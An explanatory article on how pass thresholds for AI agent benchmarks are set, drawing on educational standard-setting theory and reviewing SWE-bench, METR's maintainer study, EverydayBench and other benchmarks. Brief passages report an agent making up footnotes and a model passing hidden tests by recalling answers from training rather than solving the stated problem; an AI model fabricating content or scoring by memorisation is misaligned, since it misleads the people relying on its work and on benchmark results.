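# Setting Pass Thresholds for AI Agent Evaluations with Standard-Setting Methods

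## Pass thresholds and the scoring of agent work

An AI agent is a system, today usually built around a language model, that works through a task in many steps using tools such as a web browser, a spreadsheet or a code editor. The finished result, such as a file, a report or a code change, is called the deliverable. Evaluators grade these deliverables, and for many purposes the grading must end in a yes-or-no decision. The pass threshold, or cut score, is the point on the scoring scale where that decision changes. Specialists in educational and professional testing have worked on where to put that point since the 1950s, and they call this work standard setting.

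Suppose a bank gives an agent three years of a company's accounts and a loan application, and asks for a two-page memo advising the credit committee whether to lend. The agent returns a tidy memo. The revenue figures match the accounts, and the recommendation to lend follows from the numbers in the memo. But the debt total is too low, because the agent overlooked the company's lease obligations, which appear only in a note to the accounts. A scorer must decide whether the memo is still good enough to pass.

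A grader might use these ten yes-or-no criteria, each worth 10 points. The task and the criteria are fictitious.

| No. | Criterion |
|---|---|
| 1 | Revenue and profit for all three years match the accounts |
| 2 | The debt total includes the lease obligations in the notes |
| 3 | The ratio of operating profit to interest payments is correct |
| 4 | The cash-flow forecast covers the full term of the loan |
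| 5 | The assumptions behind the forecast appear in the memo |
| 6 | The memo includes a test of the forecast against a fall in sales |
| 7 | The memo covers the company's dependence on its largest customer |
| 8 | The recommendation follows from the figures |
| 9 | Each figure carries a reference to its place in the accounts |
| 10 | The memo fits on two pages |

The memo without the leases meets the other nine criteria and scores 90 out of 100, but a loan officer might still refuse to show it to a committee.

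### How a deliverable gets its score

Evaluators can often use a program to score software tasks. An automatic test runs the agent's code and compares the output with the expected output. It does this cheaply and gives nearly the same score every time, but someone must be able to specify the right result in advance, in a form that a program can check. For the memo, a script could count the pages and compare the revenue figures with the accounts, but it would have trouble with criterion 8.

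For such work, evaluators usually write a rubric, which is a list of criteria, often weighted, like the one above. A grader then applies the rubric to the deliverable. People with experience in the field are the obvious graders, but they are slow and expensive, and two credit analysts may read the same paragraph differently. A model grader is a language model or agent that replaces the human grader, taking the task, the deliverable and the rubric and returning the marks. Model graders make it affordable to score thousands of deliverables, but they also make errors. Either kind of grader can also give one overall verdict without a rubric.

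These methods produce scores but no pass threshold. If a code change passes 19 of 20 automatic tests, someone, usually the benchmark's designer, still has to decide whether 19 is enough.

### Performance standard and cut score

The usual vocabulary for this decision comes from the measurement theorist Michael Kane, who distinguished between a performance standard and a passing score in 1994. Cizek quotes the distinction in *Setting Passing Scores* (1996), a teaching module. The performance standard is "the minimally adequate level of performance for some purpose", stated in words. The passing score, or cut score, is the point on the score scale used to apply that standard. For the memo, the performance standard might be that a committee member can rely on it without redoing the analysis, and the cut score would be some number between 0 and 100.

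Editing a rubric can change the cut score without changing the performance standard. If five easy formatting criteria worth 10 points each are added to a 100-point rubric, a barely acceptable memo can gain up to 50 points without being any better, so the cut score has to rise. Even specialists blur the terms. Cizek, Bunch and Koons (2004) remark in *Setting Performance Standards* that people frequently use "performance standard" as a synonym for the cut score. This confusion matters in practice because if a benchmark's designers publish only the number, readers cannot tell what kind of work a pass represents.

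Kane's phrase "for some purpose" also matters, because a memo that an analyst will check line by line can be rougher than one that goes straight to the committee. Professional credentials also vary with purpose. In *Assessment for Licensing and Certification*, Margolis, Lipner and Buckendahl (2025) explain that licensing tends to be the requirement for entering a profession, while certification tends to reflect more advanced practice. A licensed doctor, for example, trains further and passes more examinations to become a board-certified plastic surgeon. Both aim to protect the public by ensuring at least a minimum of competence, so the focus is on the lowest acceptable level of work. Cizek observes that all standard setting needs some reference to a hypothetical minimally competent person or to borderline performance, meaning work that is only just acceptable.

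He defines standard setting as "the proper following of a prescribed, rational system of rules or procedures" that ends in a number separating two or more levels of performance. He modelled the definition on the legal idea of due process and deliberately left out any mention of a true cut score. Early standard setters often worked as if a right answer existed, as a population average does, and their job was to estimate it. By the late 1970s critics were calling the whole exercise arbitrary, and a growing number of specialists dropped the estimation view. Under the procedural definition, an outsider can check who the judges were, what instructions they had, and which rule turned their judgements into a score.

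Cizek and colleagues stress that a panel of judges usually recommends a pass threshold, which a body with the authority to set it, such as a medical board or a state board of education, can then adopt, adjust or reject. When one team writes an agent benchmark, grades the work and sets the threshold, no separate body reviews that choice.

Kane's first question was whether a passing score is necessary or useful. A team that only wants to know which of two agents writes better memos can compare average scores. A team needs a threshold when someone will act on a pass or fail result, for instance by sending the agent's memos to the committee without review. The Educational Testing Service's *Cut Scores Primer* recommends spelling out how the cut score is supposed to produce each benefit that people expect from it. Some of those benefits may turn out to depend on quite different reforms.

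### What the testing profession asks of a cut score

*The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* is the main professional code for tests in the United States. Three organizations publish it jointly: the National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME), the American Psychological Association (APA) and the American Educational Research Association (AERA). The current edition dates from 2014, and a joint committee is working on its successor.

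In the chapter *Validity*, the three bodies ask for a rationale for each intended interpretation of test scores and a summary of the evidence and theory behind it. This applies to "fit for the committee" because it is an interpretation of a memo's score. The 1999 edition, which Cizek and colleagues quote, already had a rule that the developer should document the rationale and procedures that led to the cut scores.

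Where a test's validation rests partly on expert opinion, *Validity* requires developers to describe how they selected the experts, what qualifications, experience and training the experts had, whether they judged independently, and how closely they agreed. According to the accompanying comment, this includes setting cut scores. The comment also calls for a precise definition of "agreement", since experts who match after a discussion may have differed widely before it, and matching within two points is easier than matching exactly. Experts may reach a consensus together, but their judgements should not then be treated as statistically independent.

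A third group of requirements concerns error near the cut. Scores vary when testers repeat a test, and the standard error of measurement expresses how much. AERA, APA and NCME want developers to report it near each cut score, because even a large error may not change the result for a candidate far above or below the cut. On the memo scale, for example, one disputed yes or no moves the score by 10 points, which can change the result for a memo exactly on the cut but not for one 30 points above it. The three organizations also want an estimate of the percentage of test takers who would receive the same classification twice. Failing acceptable work because of such an error is a false fail, and passing unacceptable work is a false pass. How much precision developers need depends on the stakes, and less may be enough where people can easily correct a wrong decision or will check it against other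 information.

### One deliverable and a whole system

Agent evaluations involve a second threshold, the share of tasks a system must pass to be considered good enough, which is easy to confuse with the cut score for a single deliverable. Suppose two agents each write ten memos. Agent X scores 70 on every memo, while agent Y scores 100 on seven and 0 on three, so both average 70 points. If the cut score for a memo is 60, agent X passes all ten tasks and agent Y passes seven. If the cut score is 80, agent X passes none and agent Y still passes seven. A headline figure of "70%" could be the average score or the pass rate, and agent X's pass rate is far from 70% at either cut score.

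The bank must still decide whether to use either agent. It might require nine acceptable memos in ten, or accept seven if an analyst reads every memo anyway. This judgement is about the system and the checks around it, and is separate from judging whether a given memo is acceptable.

The distinction affects how methods carry over from examinations. In a multiple-choice examination, each question is right or wrong, and the cut score is set on the candidate's total. An evaluator who borrows such a method can treat the ten criteria as the questions, which gives a cut score for one memo, or treat the tasks of a whole benchmark as the questions, which gives a cut score for the system. Both are legitimate if the evaluator makes clear whether the cut score applies to a memo or to the system.

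### Rules for combining criteria

A compensatory rule applies the pass threshold to the total score, so strength on one criterion can offset weakness on another. A conjunctive rule requires a deliverable to meet every criterion. Ten yes-or-no criteria allow 1,024 patterns of marks, only one of which passes under a conjunctive rule. Under a compensatory rule with an illustrative threshold of 80 percent, a memo can miss up to two criteria, so 56 patterns pass. If one of the criteria is a correct debt total, the memo gets that total wrong in 10 of those 56 patterns.

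Compensation is hard to reconcile with a detailed performance standard. Cizek and colleagues describe the problem in school tests, where officials write a precise list of what students at a given level know, then assign students to levels by total score. Almost always, some students at the level do not know everything on the list. Similarly, if the bank's performance standard includes a correct debt total, an agent that passes at 80 points may still have the total wrong.

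The conjunctive rule avoids this but is more sensitive to grading errors. If a grader wrongly marks "no" on one criterion in twenty, independently each time, the chance that a flawless memo gets all ten marks right is 0.95^10, or about 0.60, so it fails 40% of the time. With the compensatory line at 80, the memo fails only if the same grader makes at least three mistakes, which happens about 1% of the time. Evaluators can also combine the rules, for example by requiring both a total of 80 points and a pass on criterion 2. Ten of the 56 passing patterns would then fail. The choice depends mostly on whether a false pass or a false fail does more damage.

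Thresholds can also be relative or absolute. A relative standard depends on how a group performs. One version that Cizek mentions puts the pass mark one standard deviation below the group's average. If five agents score 40, 50, 60, 70 and 80 on the memo, the average is 60, the standard deviation is about 14, and the pass mark is about 46. If every agent then improves by 20 points, the pass mark rises to about 66, so a memo worth 60 points passes in the first round and fails in the second. An absolute standard depends only on a judgement of what is adequate. For credentials, the 1999 Standards firmly favoured an absolute standard. In the text that Cizek and colleagues reproduce, the passing level should depend on what acceptable practice requires, and nobody should adjust it to control how many people pass.

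### Agreement between graders

Since so much depends on graders, evaluators need a measure of how far two of them agree. The plain percentage flatters them, because two graders who pass nearly everything will agree most of the time without reading carefully. Kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Say that two graders each give a pass or a fail to the same 100 memos.

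| | Grader B: pass | Grader B: fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader A: pass | 60 | 10 | 70 |
| Grader A: fail | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

The two raters agree on 80 of the 100 memos, so observed agreement is 0.80. Each passes 70% of the memos. If they passed memos at that rate without regard to quality, they would both pass a memo with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 and both fail it with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, which makes chance agreement 0.58. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.52, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

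If each grader instead passes 90 of the 100 memos, with 80 passes in common and no fails in common, they still agree on 80 memos. Chance agreement is now 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82, so kappa is about −0.11, slightly worse than chance. Anyone interpreting an 80% agreement rate therefore needs to know how often the graders pass memos.

High agreement among raters on one set of memos is also no evidence of how good the agent's next memo will be. Raters can be consistent when the test taker is not, so AERA, APA and NCME ask developers to distinguish between data from several panels scoring the same products, one panel scoring successive new products, and several panels scoring new products. For example, raters could be unanimous about each of two memos even if the agent read the notes to the accounts for only one of them.

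## How agent benchmarks decide that a task is passed

Benchmark designers use several pass rules, and the same deliverable can pass under one and fail under another. For example, the loan memo that left out the leases scored 90 out of 100. It fails if every check must succeed or if the designer marked the debt total as mandatory, but it passes if the only requirement is a score of at least 85 percent. If a former credit officer rates the memo for accuracy, analysis and presentation, the result depends on how many points the officer takes off for the missing leases. Recent benchmarks use all four rules, and some of their designers explain the chosen numbers much better than others. A few benchmarks, such as GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, instead have people compare the agent's deliverable with a professional's.

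### Hidden tests

SWE-bench, a benchmark of software repairs released in 2023, draws its problems from 12 open-source Python projects. Each problem pairs an issue (a bug report or request) with the pull request (the code change) that resolved it. The agent receives the text of the issue and the code as it stood before the fix. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that two sets of tests then decide the result. The first set fails on the old code and should pass once the agent has fixed the issue. The second set passes on the old code and is run again afterwards to check that the agent has not broken anything else. The agent sees neither set and passes the problem only if every test passes.

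This is a conjunctive rule with the cut score at 100 percent. That cut score is easy to justify if each test checks only what any correct fix must do, but many of the tests check more than that. They come from the original pull request, so they can depend on details of that particular fix. In a problem from the project pylint, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`. This name does not appear in the issue, so a working fix that uses another name fails with an import error. In a problem from the mathematics library sympy, the original pull request resolved three issues, and the tests cover all three even though the task description covers only one.

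OpenAI had tried to remove such problems in 2024 by having three engineers review each of 1,699 SWE-bench problems. It kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. In February 2026 it published an audit of 138 of those 500, chosen because its o3 model had not solved them consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4 percent. Of the 138, 35.5 percent had tests that enforced an unstated implementation detail, 18.8 percent had tests for features missing from the description, and the rest of the faulty problems had other faults. The 59.4 percent does not apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI picked problems that a strong model kept failing. But the faulty problems number about 82, or 16 percent of the 500. An agent that relied only on the task descriptions would therefore struggle to get much above 84 percent, and the best score at the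 time was 80.9 percent.

Overly strict tests also change the meaning of a pass. When they depend on unstated details, an agent that saw the answer in training has an advantage over one that only understood the problem. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had classed as almost impossible. In one of them, from the web framework Django, the tests required a parameter that the task description did not mention. The model's reasoning shows that it recalled the parameter from Django's release notes.

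OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew that recommendation later in 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of the newer benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. A review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final call, counted 200 broken tasks, and a separate review by five engineers per task counted 249. Some tests were too strict. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task that called for one space where the hidden test expected two. Other tests were loose enough to pass an incomplete fix, which was the engineers' most common label for 9.4 percent of the benchmark. OpenAI attributes the strictness to the tests' origin in pull requests, where developers write them to validate one specific change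 rather than to define in general when a problem is solved.

### Maintainers' verdicts on code that passes

METR is a research organization that measures what AI agents can do. In a March 2026 study, it asked software maintainers, the developers who decide which changes enter a project, whether they would accept code that passes the tests. It recruited four active maintainers, two from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest. These three projects supply 95 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified.

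The maintainers reviewed 296 patches (code changes) by five models: three versions of Claude Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5. They accepted each patch or requested changes, and gave a reason for any rejection. METR did not tell them which patches came from AI. It did tell them that the patches had passed an automated grader, because the maintainers could not run the project's usual automatic checks. It also asked them to overlook missing tests, since nobody had instructed the agents to write proper ones.

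For the main analysis, METR sent maintainers only patches that had passed SWE-bench's tests and counted every other patch as a rejection. This assumes that the tests never fail a patch that a maintainer would accept. As a check, maintainers also looked at 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found valid work on only one issue. This result appears to contradict OpenAI's audit, but OpenAI looked at problems that a strong model kept failing, while METR's 31 patches came from a pilot and a follow-up check, not from a random draw.

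Scores based on maintainers' decisions averaged 24.2 percentage points below scores based on tests (standard error 2.7 points). METR concludes that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the patches that pass the tests. Many of the complaints concerned style or the project's coding conventions. Other patches broke unrelated code or did not solve the issue, even though they passed every test.

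The 24 points already include a correction for the maintainers' own inconsistency. METR had mixed in 47 "golden" patches, the human-written changes that the projects had really merged in the past. The maintainers accepted only 68 percent of them. They did rate about 85 percent of the golden patches as at least 80 percent of the way to being mergeable, so much of the disagreement was about finishing touches. METR takes the 68 percent as the best score that anyone could expect from these reviewers, and divides by it:

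adjusted score = share of patches accepted / 0.68

If maintainers accept 34 percent of a model's patches, dividing by their acceptance rate for the golden patches gives an adjusted score of 50 percent. The test-based score doesn't change, because all the golden patches pass the tests. Without this adjustment, the average gap between test-based scores and maintainers' acceptance rates is 34.9 points.

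Dividing by 0.68 gives the true share of acceptable patches only if maintainers reject acceptable patches at the same rate whoever wrote them, and never accept a bad one. Suppose they accept 68 percent of an agent's good patches and a hypothetical 10 percent of its bad ones. If a share *q* of the patches is good, an observed acceptance rate of 34 percent means that 0.68*q* + 0.10(1 − *q*) = 0.34. Then *q* is about 41 percent, not the 50 percent that dividing by 0.68 gives.

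The baseline is also uncertain because it comes from only 47 patches. By the usual formula, its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 55 to 81 percent, so the same model's true adjusted score could be anywhere from 42 to 62 percent. METR's published intervals leave this uncertainty out. Some golden patches may also have been rejected because the projects have raised their standards since merging them, not because of noise.

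METR adds several caveats. It does not claim that the agents were incapable of passing review, since better instructions might have prevented many of the complaints. The agents had one attempt each, while human developers usually revise their work after feedback. The study covers one benchmark and one agent setup, and the maintainers may have recognized some of the golden patches. The gap also varied between projects, from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest. Weak evidence suggests that the gap grows by 9.6 points a year, but the estimate falls to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when METR includes only models that were the best available at the time.

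The models are also old by now, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 2025. METR notes that later models might perform differently, so the 24 points are a poor guide to how current agents would do. The result still matters for pass thresholds because two reasonable definitions of a pass gave very different scores for the same patches.

### A fixed percentage with a floor

Many agent tasks produce deliverables that can't be checked by running tests. *EverydayBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) contains 77 such tasks, including choosing products, planning trips and preparing files from information on the live web. Each task has about four components, such as a table or a written recommendation. A model grader scores each component from 1 to 5, using descriptions of what earns a 1, a 3 and a 5 for that component. The task passes if the weighted total is at least 85 percent and no component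 scores below 3.

Huang and colleagues give reasons for both the 85 percent threshold and the floor on component scores. On a five-point scale, 85 percent is an average of 4.25, so a deliverable has to match the top description on a substantial share of its weight. The floor prevents strong components from making up for a deficient one. With four equally weighted components, for example, scores of 5, 5, 4 and 3 and scores of 5, 5, 5 and 2 both come to 85 percent, but only the first set passes. Huang and colleagues explain how demanding the threshold is, but not why a user should accept work at 85 percent and reject it at 80.

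They also recalculated the results of 1,463 runs by 19 configurations using other cutoffs, keeping the floor at 3. Each configuration combines a model, the software that runs it and an effort setting. The last column of the table compares the order of the configurations at each cutoff with their order at 85 percent, and 1 means the order is identical.

| Cutoff | All runs that pass | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Sol | Rank correlation with the order at 85% |
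|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 53.86% | 85.71% | 62.34% | 62.34% | 0.974 |
| 80% | 44.09% | 75.32% | 58.44% | 50.65% | 0.979 |
| 85% | 31.72% | 54.55% | 38.96% | 42.86% | 1.000 |
| 90% | 18.39% | 33.77% | 19.48% | 29.87% | 0.942 |
| 95% | 7.38% | 11.69% | 6.49% | 11.69% | 0.868 |

Every row uses the same deliverables and grades, but Claude Opus 5.5 completes six tasks in seven at the lowest cutoff and about one in nine at the highest. The ranking of the systems hardly changes at cutoffs up to 90 percent, and either Opus 5.5 or another Claude model, Fable 5.1, is first or tied for first at every cutoff. An arbitrary cutoff therefore undermines claims about level, such as "this agent completes half of its tasks", much more than claims about rank, such as "this agent is better than that one".

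The ranking is stable partly because pass rates vary widely across the 19 configurations, from 9 to 55 percent at the standard cutoff. Configurations with similar pass rates do change places when the cutoff changes. GPT-6 Sol leads GPT-5.6 Sol by eight points at a cutoff of 80 percent but trails it by four points at 85 percent. These gaps are only about six and three tasks out of 77, so both are weak evidence that one model is better.

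Removing the floor lets only five more of the 1,463 runs pass, because a deliverable with one component at 2 needs almost perfect scores elsewhere to reach 85 percent. Raising the floor to 4 lowers the overall pass rate from 31.72 to 28.78 percent.

EverydayBench also checks facts separately, by comparing the agent's claims with the web pages it cites. The grader receives the findings, but a false claim does not automatically fail the task. Huang and colleagues argue that a single finding, such as a page that will not load, may matter little to the deliverable. That reasoning is sensible for a dead link, but not for a mistake like the wrong debt total in the loan memo.

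### Mandatory criteria plus a percentage

Designers can protect such a figure by making it mandatory. *JoyFrontBench* (Qiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this for 100 small web applications, based on interviews with more than 30 software developers and data analysts at the Chinese retailer JD.com. It divides each application into tasks, and most tasks into yes-or-no criteria. Before any agent starts work, annotators mark criteria as mandatory if they check whether a necessary step works and whether its result is correct, including, where relevant, whether the result is still there after the user reloads the page. Any task with a mandatory criterion is a core task.

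A core task passes if the agent's application meets all of the task's mandatory criteria and at least 80 percent of all its criteria. The application as a whole passes if it runs and every core task passes in the same attempt. One example, a personal-finance dashboard, failed despite an average task score of 90.48 percent because it did not reject invalid amounts, which was a mandatory criterion. When the tester entered a transfer of −5 dollars, the dashboard dropped the minus sign without warning and prompted the tester to confirm a 5-dollar transfer. Across five models on the 70 test problems, the average task score was 87.69 percent, but only 51.52 percent of the applications passed.

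The mandatory criteria follow from what the user is trying to do. The 80 percent threshold has a weaker basis. Qiao and colleagues tried thresholds of 75, 80 and 90 percent on 30 public problems, and the share of applications that passed was 58.22, 50.89 and 44.89 percent, respectively. They chose 80 based on these changes and the small number of criteria per task, and fixed it before scoring the 70 test problems. Fixing it in advance stops anyone from adjusting the threshold to suit the test results, but it doesn't show that users would accept an application at 80 percent and reject one at 75.

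The 80 percent threshold is much stricter than it sounds because each task has few criteria. The benchmark has 2,596 criteria for 764 tasks, or about 3.4 per task. An agent that misses one of four criteria has met 75 percent and fails the task. The agent can miss a criterion and still pass only if the task has at least five.

| Criteria in the task | Misses allowed at 75% | Misses allowed at 80% | Misses allowed at 90% |
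|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

On the public problems, 86.6 percent of core tasks have so few criteria that an agent must meet all of them to reach a threshold of 80 percent. At a threshold of 90 percent, this is true of 99.1 percent of core tasks. For most core tasks, then, the annotators' choice of mandatory criteria does not affect the result, because the agent has to meet every criterion anyway.

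An animated drawing of an octopus playing the drums failed under the percentage rule even though it met all six mandatory criteria. The arms did not taper naturally, and the drums did not move when the sticks hit them, which left two core tasks at 75 and 50 percent. Of the failed runs on the public problems that had valid judgements, 28.6 percent failed only because of this rule. It is unclear whether a customer would have rejected the drawing. Qiao and colleagues compared the model grader with people on single criteria, but say that nobody has yet made this comparison for pass decisions on whole applications. The same arithmetic affects Vibe Code Bench, another benchmark they describe, where a workflow passes if 90 percent of its steps succeed, so a workflow with fewer than ten steps passes only if every step succeeds.

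### An accept rule over expert ratings

Human experts can rate the deliverable directly, but a benchmark still needs a rule for turning their ratings into a pass or fail. *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (Asthana, Saksena and Sahu, May 2026) reports results for three agents on 70 management-consulting assignments. Each of the 210 responses went through about 15 yes-or-no checks. A former consultant then rated it from 0 to 3 on five criteria: accuracy of the data, quality of the analysis, relevance, correct execution of calculations and other operations, and format. A response is accepted if it passes at least 80 percent of the checks, has an average rating of at least 2.5, and has no rating of 0. Under this rule, 11 of the 70 responses from OpenAI's o3-deep-research were accepted (16 percent), as were 9 each from Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro (13 percent).

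Asthana and colleagues describe this threshold as tight for current agents, and recommend the accept rate to readers who want to know whether an agent is ready for production use. They give little argument for choosing 2.5 or 80. Oddly, a response can be "acceptable" on every criterion and still fail the 2.5 cutoff. The detailed rubric gives that label to a 2, so such a response has 10 points across the five criteria. Because ratings are whole numbers, an average of 2.5 requires at least 13 of the 15 possible points, for instance three 3s and two 2s.

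Of the 59 responses that passed enough of the checks, consultants rated 42 at least 2 (acceptable) on all five criteria, but the rule accepted 29 of those. Requiring only a 2 or higher on every criterion would have raised the overall accept rate from 14 to 20 percent. Each response had one primary rater, and a second consultant checked that the ratings were defensible, so one person's choice between a 2 and a 3 could decide whether a response was accepted.

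The ban on zeros can never change a result, because a response with one zero has at most 12 points, an average of 2.4, and fails the 2.5 requirement anyway. All 57 responses with a zero also failed on other grounds. Asthana and colleagues keep the ban as a safeguard against failures that may turn up in future data. The rule could accept a response whose data are rated 1, which the rubric calls "poor", if the other four ratings are 3s, since the average is then 2.6. None of the 29 accepted responses had a rating that low.

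The consulting results also qualify the EverydayBench finding that rankings hold when the cutoff changes. On a continuous score that weights checks and ratings equally and gives 0 to any response with a zero rating, o3 averaged 61.4 points, Gemini 52.6 and Claude 38.5. The difference between o3 and Claude is statistically significant, but it almost disappears in the accept rates. The rule rejected all three agents on 45 of the 70 assignments, so accept rates show no difference between the agents on those assignments. The EverydayBench ranking also became less stable at the 95 percent cutoff, where few runs passed. Rankings by pass rate are more reliable when a fair number of deliverables pass and a fair number fail.

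### Time horizons

METR's best-known measure is the length of task that an agent can complete. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) describe how they calculated it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They first timed skilled people on tasks that take from one second to 30 hours. They then had each AI agent attempt each task about eight times and recorded every attempt as a success or a failure.

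Many of the 170 tasks have only two outcomes. Others produce a continuous score, and for each of these Kwa and colleagues set a cut score to represent human performance. For the largest group, 97 software tasks from a collection called HCAST, the cut score is the target that the human testers were trying to reach. The same target determines which human attempts count as successful, and the successful attempts are used to calculate the task's time rating. RE-Bench, a set of seven machine-learning research problems, gives people eight hours, and its cut score is the average score of human runs that lasted seven to nine hours. If human scores spread evenly around their average, about half of those runs would fail. A pass on RE-Bench therefore means that the agent did at least as well as an average expert did in a working day, but not necessarily that an employer would accept the result.

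The suite has since grown to about 230 tasks, and METR (2026) still scores attempts as pass or fail and fits the same curve to the results:

p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here p is the agent's chance of success, t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the agent's time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is 0.5, so the 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which the fitted chance of success is one half. For a success rate of 80 percent, β(log h − log t) has to be about 1.39, so the task has to be shorter than h. In the 2025 data, the 80 percent horizons were four to six times shorter than the 50 percent horizons. OpenAI's o3 model had a 50 percent horizon of about 110 minutes, which by that ratio puts its 80 percent horizon between 18 and 28 minutes.

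The 50 percent level comes from item response theory, a branch of test theory that Kwa and colleagues drew on. It defines a question's difficulty as the ability level at which a test taker has an even chance of answering correctly. The method does not imply that an agent that fails half the time is good enough to use. The measure is the amount of human labour that an agent can replace with a 50 percent success rate. One of the main authors, writing for METR (2026), warns that people often misread it as the length of time an agent can work independently. The results are of little help to a company that needs 95 percent reliability, because Kwa and colleagues had too few tasks to measure a 95 percent horizon with confidence.

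Requiring an 80 percent success rate instead of 50 percent shortens the time horizon by a factor of about five but barely changes how fast it grows. The 50 percent horizon doubled every 207 days and the 80 percent horizon every 204 days.

The rule for passing a single task can shift the level at least as much. In its maintainer study, METR calculated time horizons on SWE-bench Verified twice, once from the test results and once from the maintainers' decisions. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was about 50 minutes based on the tests and about 8 minutes based on the maintainers' decisions. Both figures are rough because the benchmark's tasks cover a narrow range of lengths and METR had to extend the fitted curve beyond the data.

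## What "acceptable" is taken to mean

Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), which introduces a benchmark of tax work, includes a case about Anna, a homeowner who moved out of her condo in August 2024. She asks whether selling it in October 2026 or January 2027 would be better for taxes. An AI agent correctly answers that either date keeps her eligible for a tax break on up to $250,000 of gains. It does not mention that she will lose her eligibility around the end of August 2027, because she must have lived in the home for two of the five years before the sale. Whether the answer is acceptable depends on what the evaluator means by "acceptable", and changing the cut score cannot settle that. Standard setters therefore write the performance standard before they choose a cut score.

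### The borderline candidate

Standard setters usually begin by imagining someone who only just deserves to pass. In 1954 Leo Nedelsky described a student on the border between an F, the failing grade, and a D, the lowest passing one. As Cizek recounts, Nedelsky defined this "F-D student" as one who knows just enough to reject the multiple-choice options that the weakest D student should recognize as wrong, and who guesses among the rest.

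In 1971 William Angoff proposed a "minimally acceptable person" instead. Judges decide whether this person could answer each question on the test. In a footnote, Angoff suggested that judges could give a probability, which amounts to estimating what proportion of such people would get the question right. Most users of the method adopted this version. Angoff's phrase fits any test, but it means little until someone specifies what the person must be acceptable for. Nedelsky's is more concrete, because instructors have met students who barely earned a D.

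Judges may also be unable to keep such a person in mind. A 1993 National Academy of Education report on how judges had set levels for the National Assessment of Educational Progress, a US school assessment, offered some evidence that they could not form the required idea or stick to it. The report called the Angoff procedure "fundamentally flawed". Three years later, Cizek noted that few researchers had tested these claims. Organizers usually try to address the problem by training the judges. They choose judges who know candidates near the pass line, and often have the judges take the test.

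That remedy is harder to apply to AI agents, because nobody has experience teaching borderline ones. Agents' abilities are also distributed differently from people's. Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, which studies AI progress, writes in *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) that AI is often good at what people find hard and bad at what they find easy. One agent he tried copied an article's text onto a publishing platform but made up the footnotes. A judge who pictures a barely competent junior employee would not expect that combination. Instead of a borderline agent, it is probably safer for judges to imagine a borderline deliverable, such as a loan memo that is only just good enough.

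### Performance level descriptors

A performance level descriptor is a short text that describes work at a given level. The US school assessment, for example, has basic, proficient and advanced levels. Judges read the descriptors before they rate anything, so that they apply a shared standard instead of their own.

A vague descriptor does not achieve this. If the bank's descriptor for the loan memo is "accurate and professional", every judge will agree with it, but they will still disagree about the memo that left out the leases. One will pass it because only one figure is wrong, and another will fail it because a figure is wrong.

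Adding detail to a descriptor helps up to a point. Requiring forty facts leaves less room for interpretation, but hardly any real memo will include all forty, and the descriptor will be useless for the next company. A detailed descriptor can also omit something important. A list for Anna's question might include both sale dates, the residence rule and the $250,000 limit. If its writer overlooked the August 2027 deadline, as the agent did, the agent's answer would meet every item.

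A descriptor can avoid both problems by describing what the reader must be able to do with the work:

> The committee can rely on the recommendation and on every figure behind it. Wording and layout may need attention, but no correction would change the recommendation or the committee's view of how much the company owes.

Under this hypothetical definition, a memo that omits the leases fails, but one that runs to three pages can still pass. Judges could still disagree about a doubtful sales forecast, so they would need to discuss a few examples before rating. They would also need to check that the cut score matches the definition. In the consulting benchmark described earlier, for example, a response rated "acceptable" on every criterion still fails.

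### Four standards for agent work

Evaluators of agents use at least four different performance standards.

| Standard | Question for the judge | Work left for people |
|---|---|---|
| It does what was asked | Does it meet the request as written? | Noticing what the request left out |
| It is usable after light edits | Is correcting it much less work than redoing it? | Checking and correcting |
| It can be sent as it is | Would the recipient accept it unchanged? | None |
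| It matches what an employer expects of staff | Would we accept this from a colleague? | The usual review |

The agent's answer to Anna meets the standard of doing what was asked. It would also be usable after light edits, because a reviewer who knows the rule could fix it by adding one sentence about the deadline. But a careful tax adviser would not send it as it is.

Ho used a practical version of the light-edits standard. He counted a task as completed if he would want to use the result. He gave Claude Opus 4.5 the data for an article, then two rounds of feedback with about forty comments. The final article was readable, but it had so many small errors that he preferred to start again. BankerToolBench, a benchmark of investment-banking tasks, turns the same idea into a scale of how ready a deliverable is for use.

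The Remote Labor Index, a set of real freelance projects, is closer to the third standard. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes the required quality as what "a paying client would actually accept". In practice, the agent passes if evaluators judge its work at least as good as a paid professional's. The two tests differ because a client might accept work that is a little worse than the professional's. The software maintainers in METR's study came closer to testing what a client would accept when they decided whether to merge a patch.

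The four standards are not successive levels of strictness. Employers routinely accept drafts from their staff that are not ready to send to a client. They also expect staff to notice problems that the request did not mention, which the first standard does not require.

### Epoch AI's employee standard

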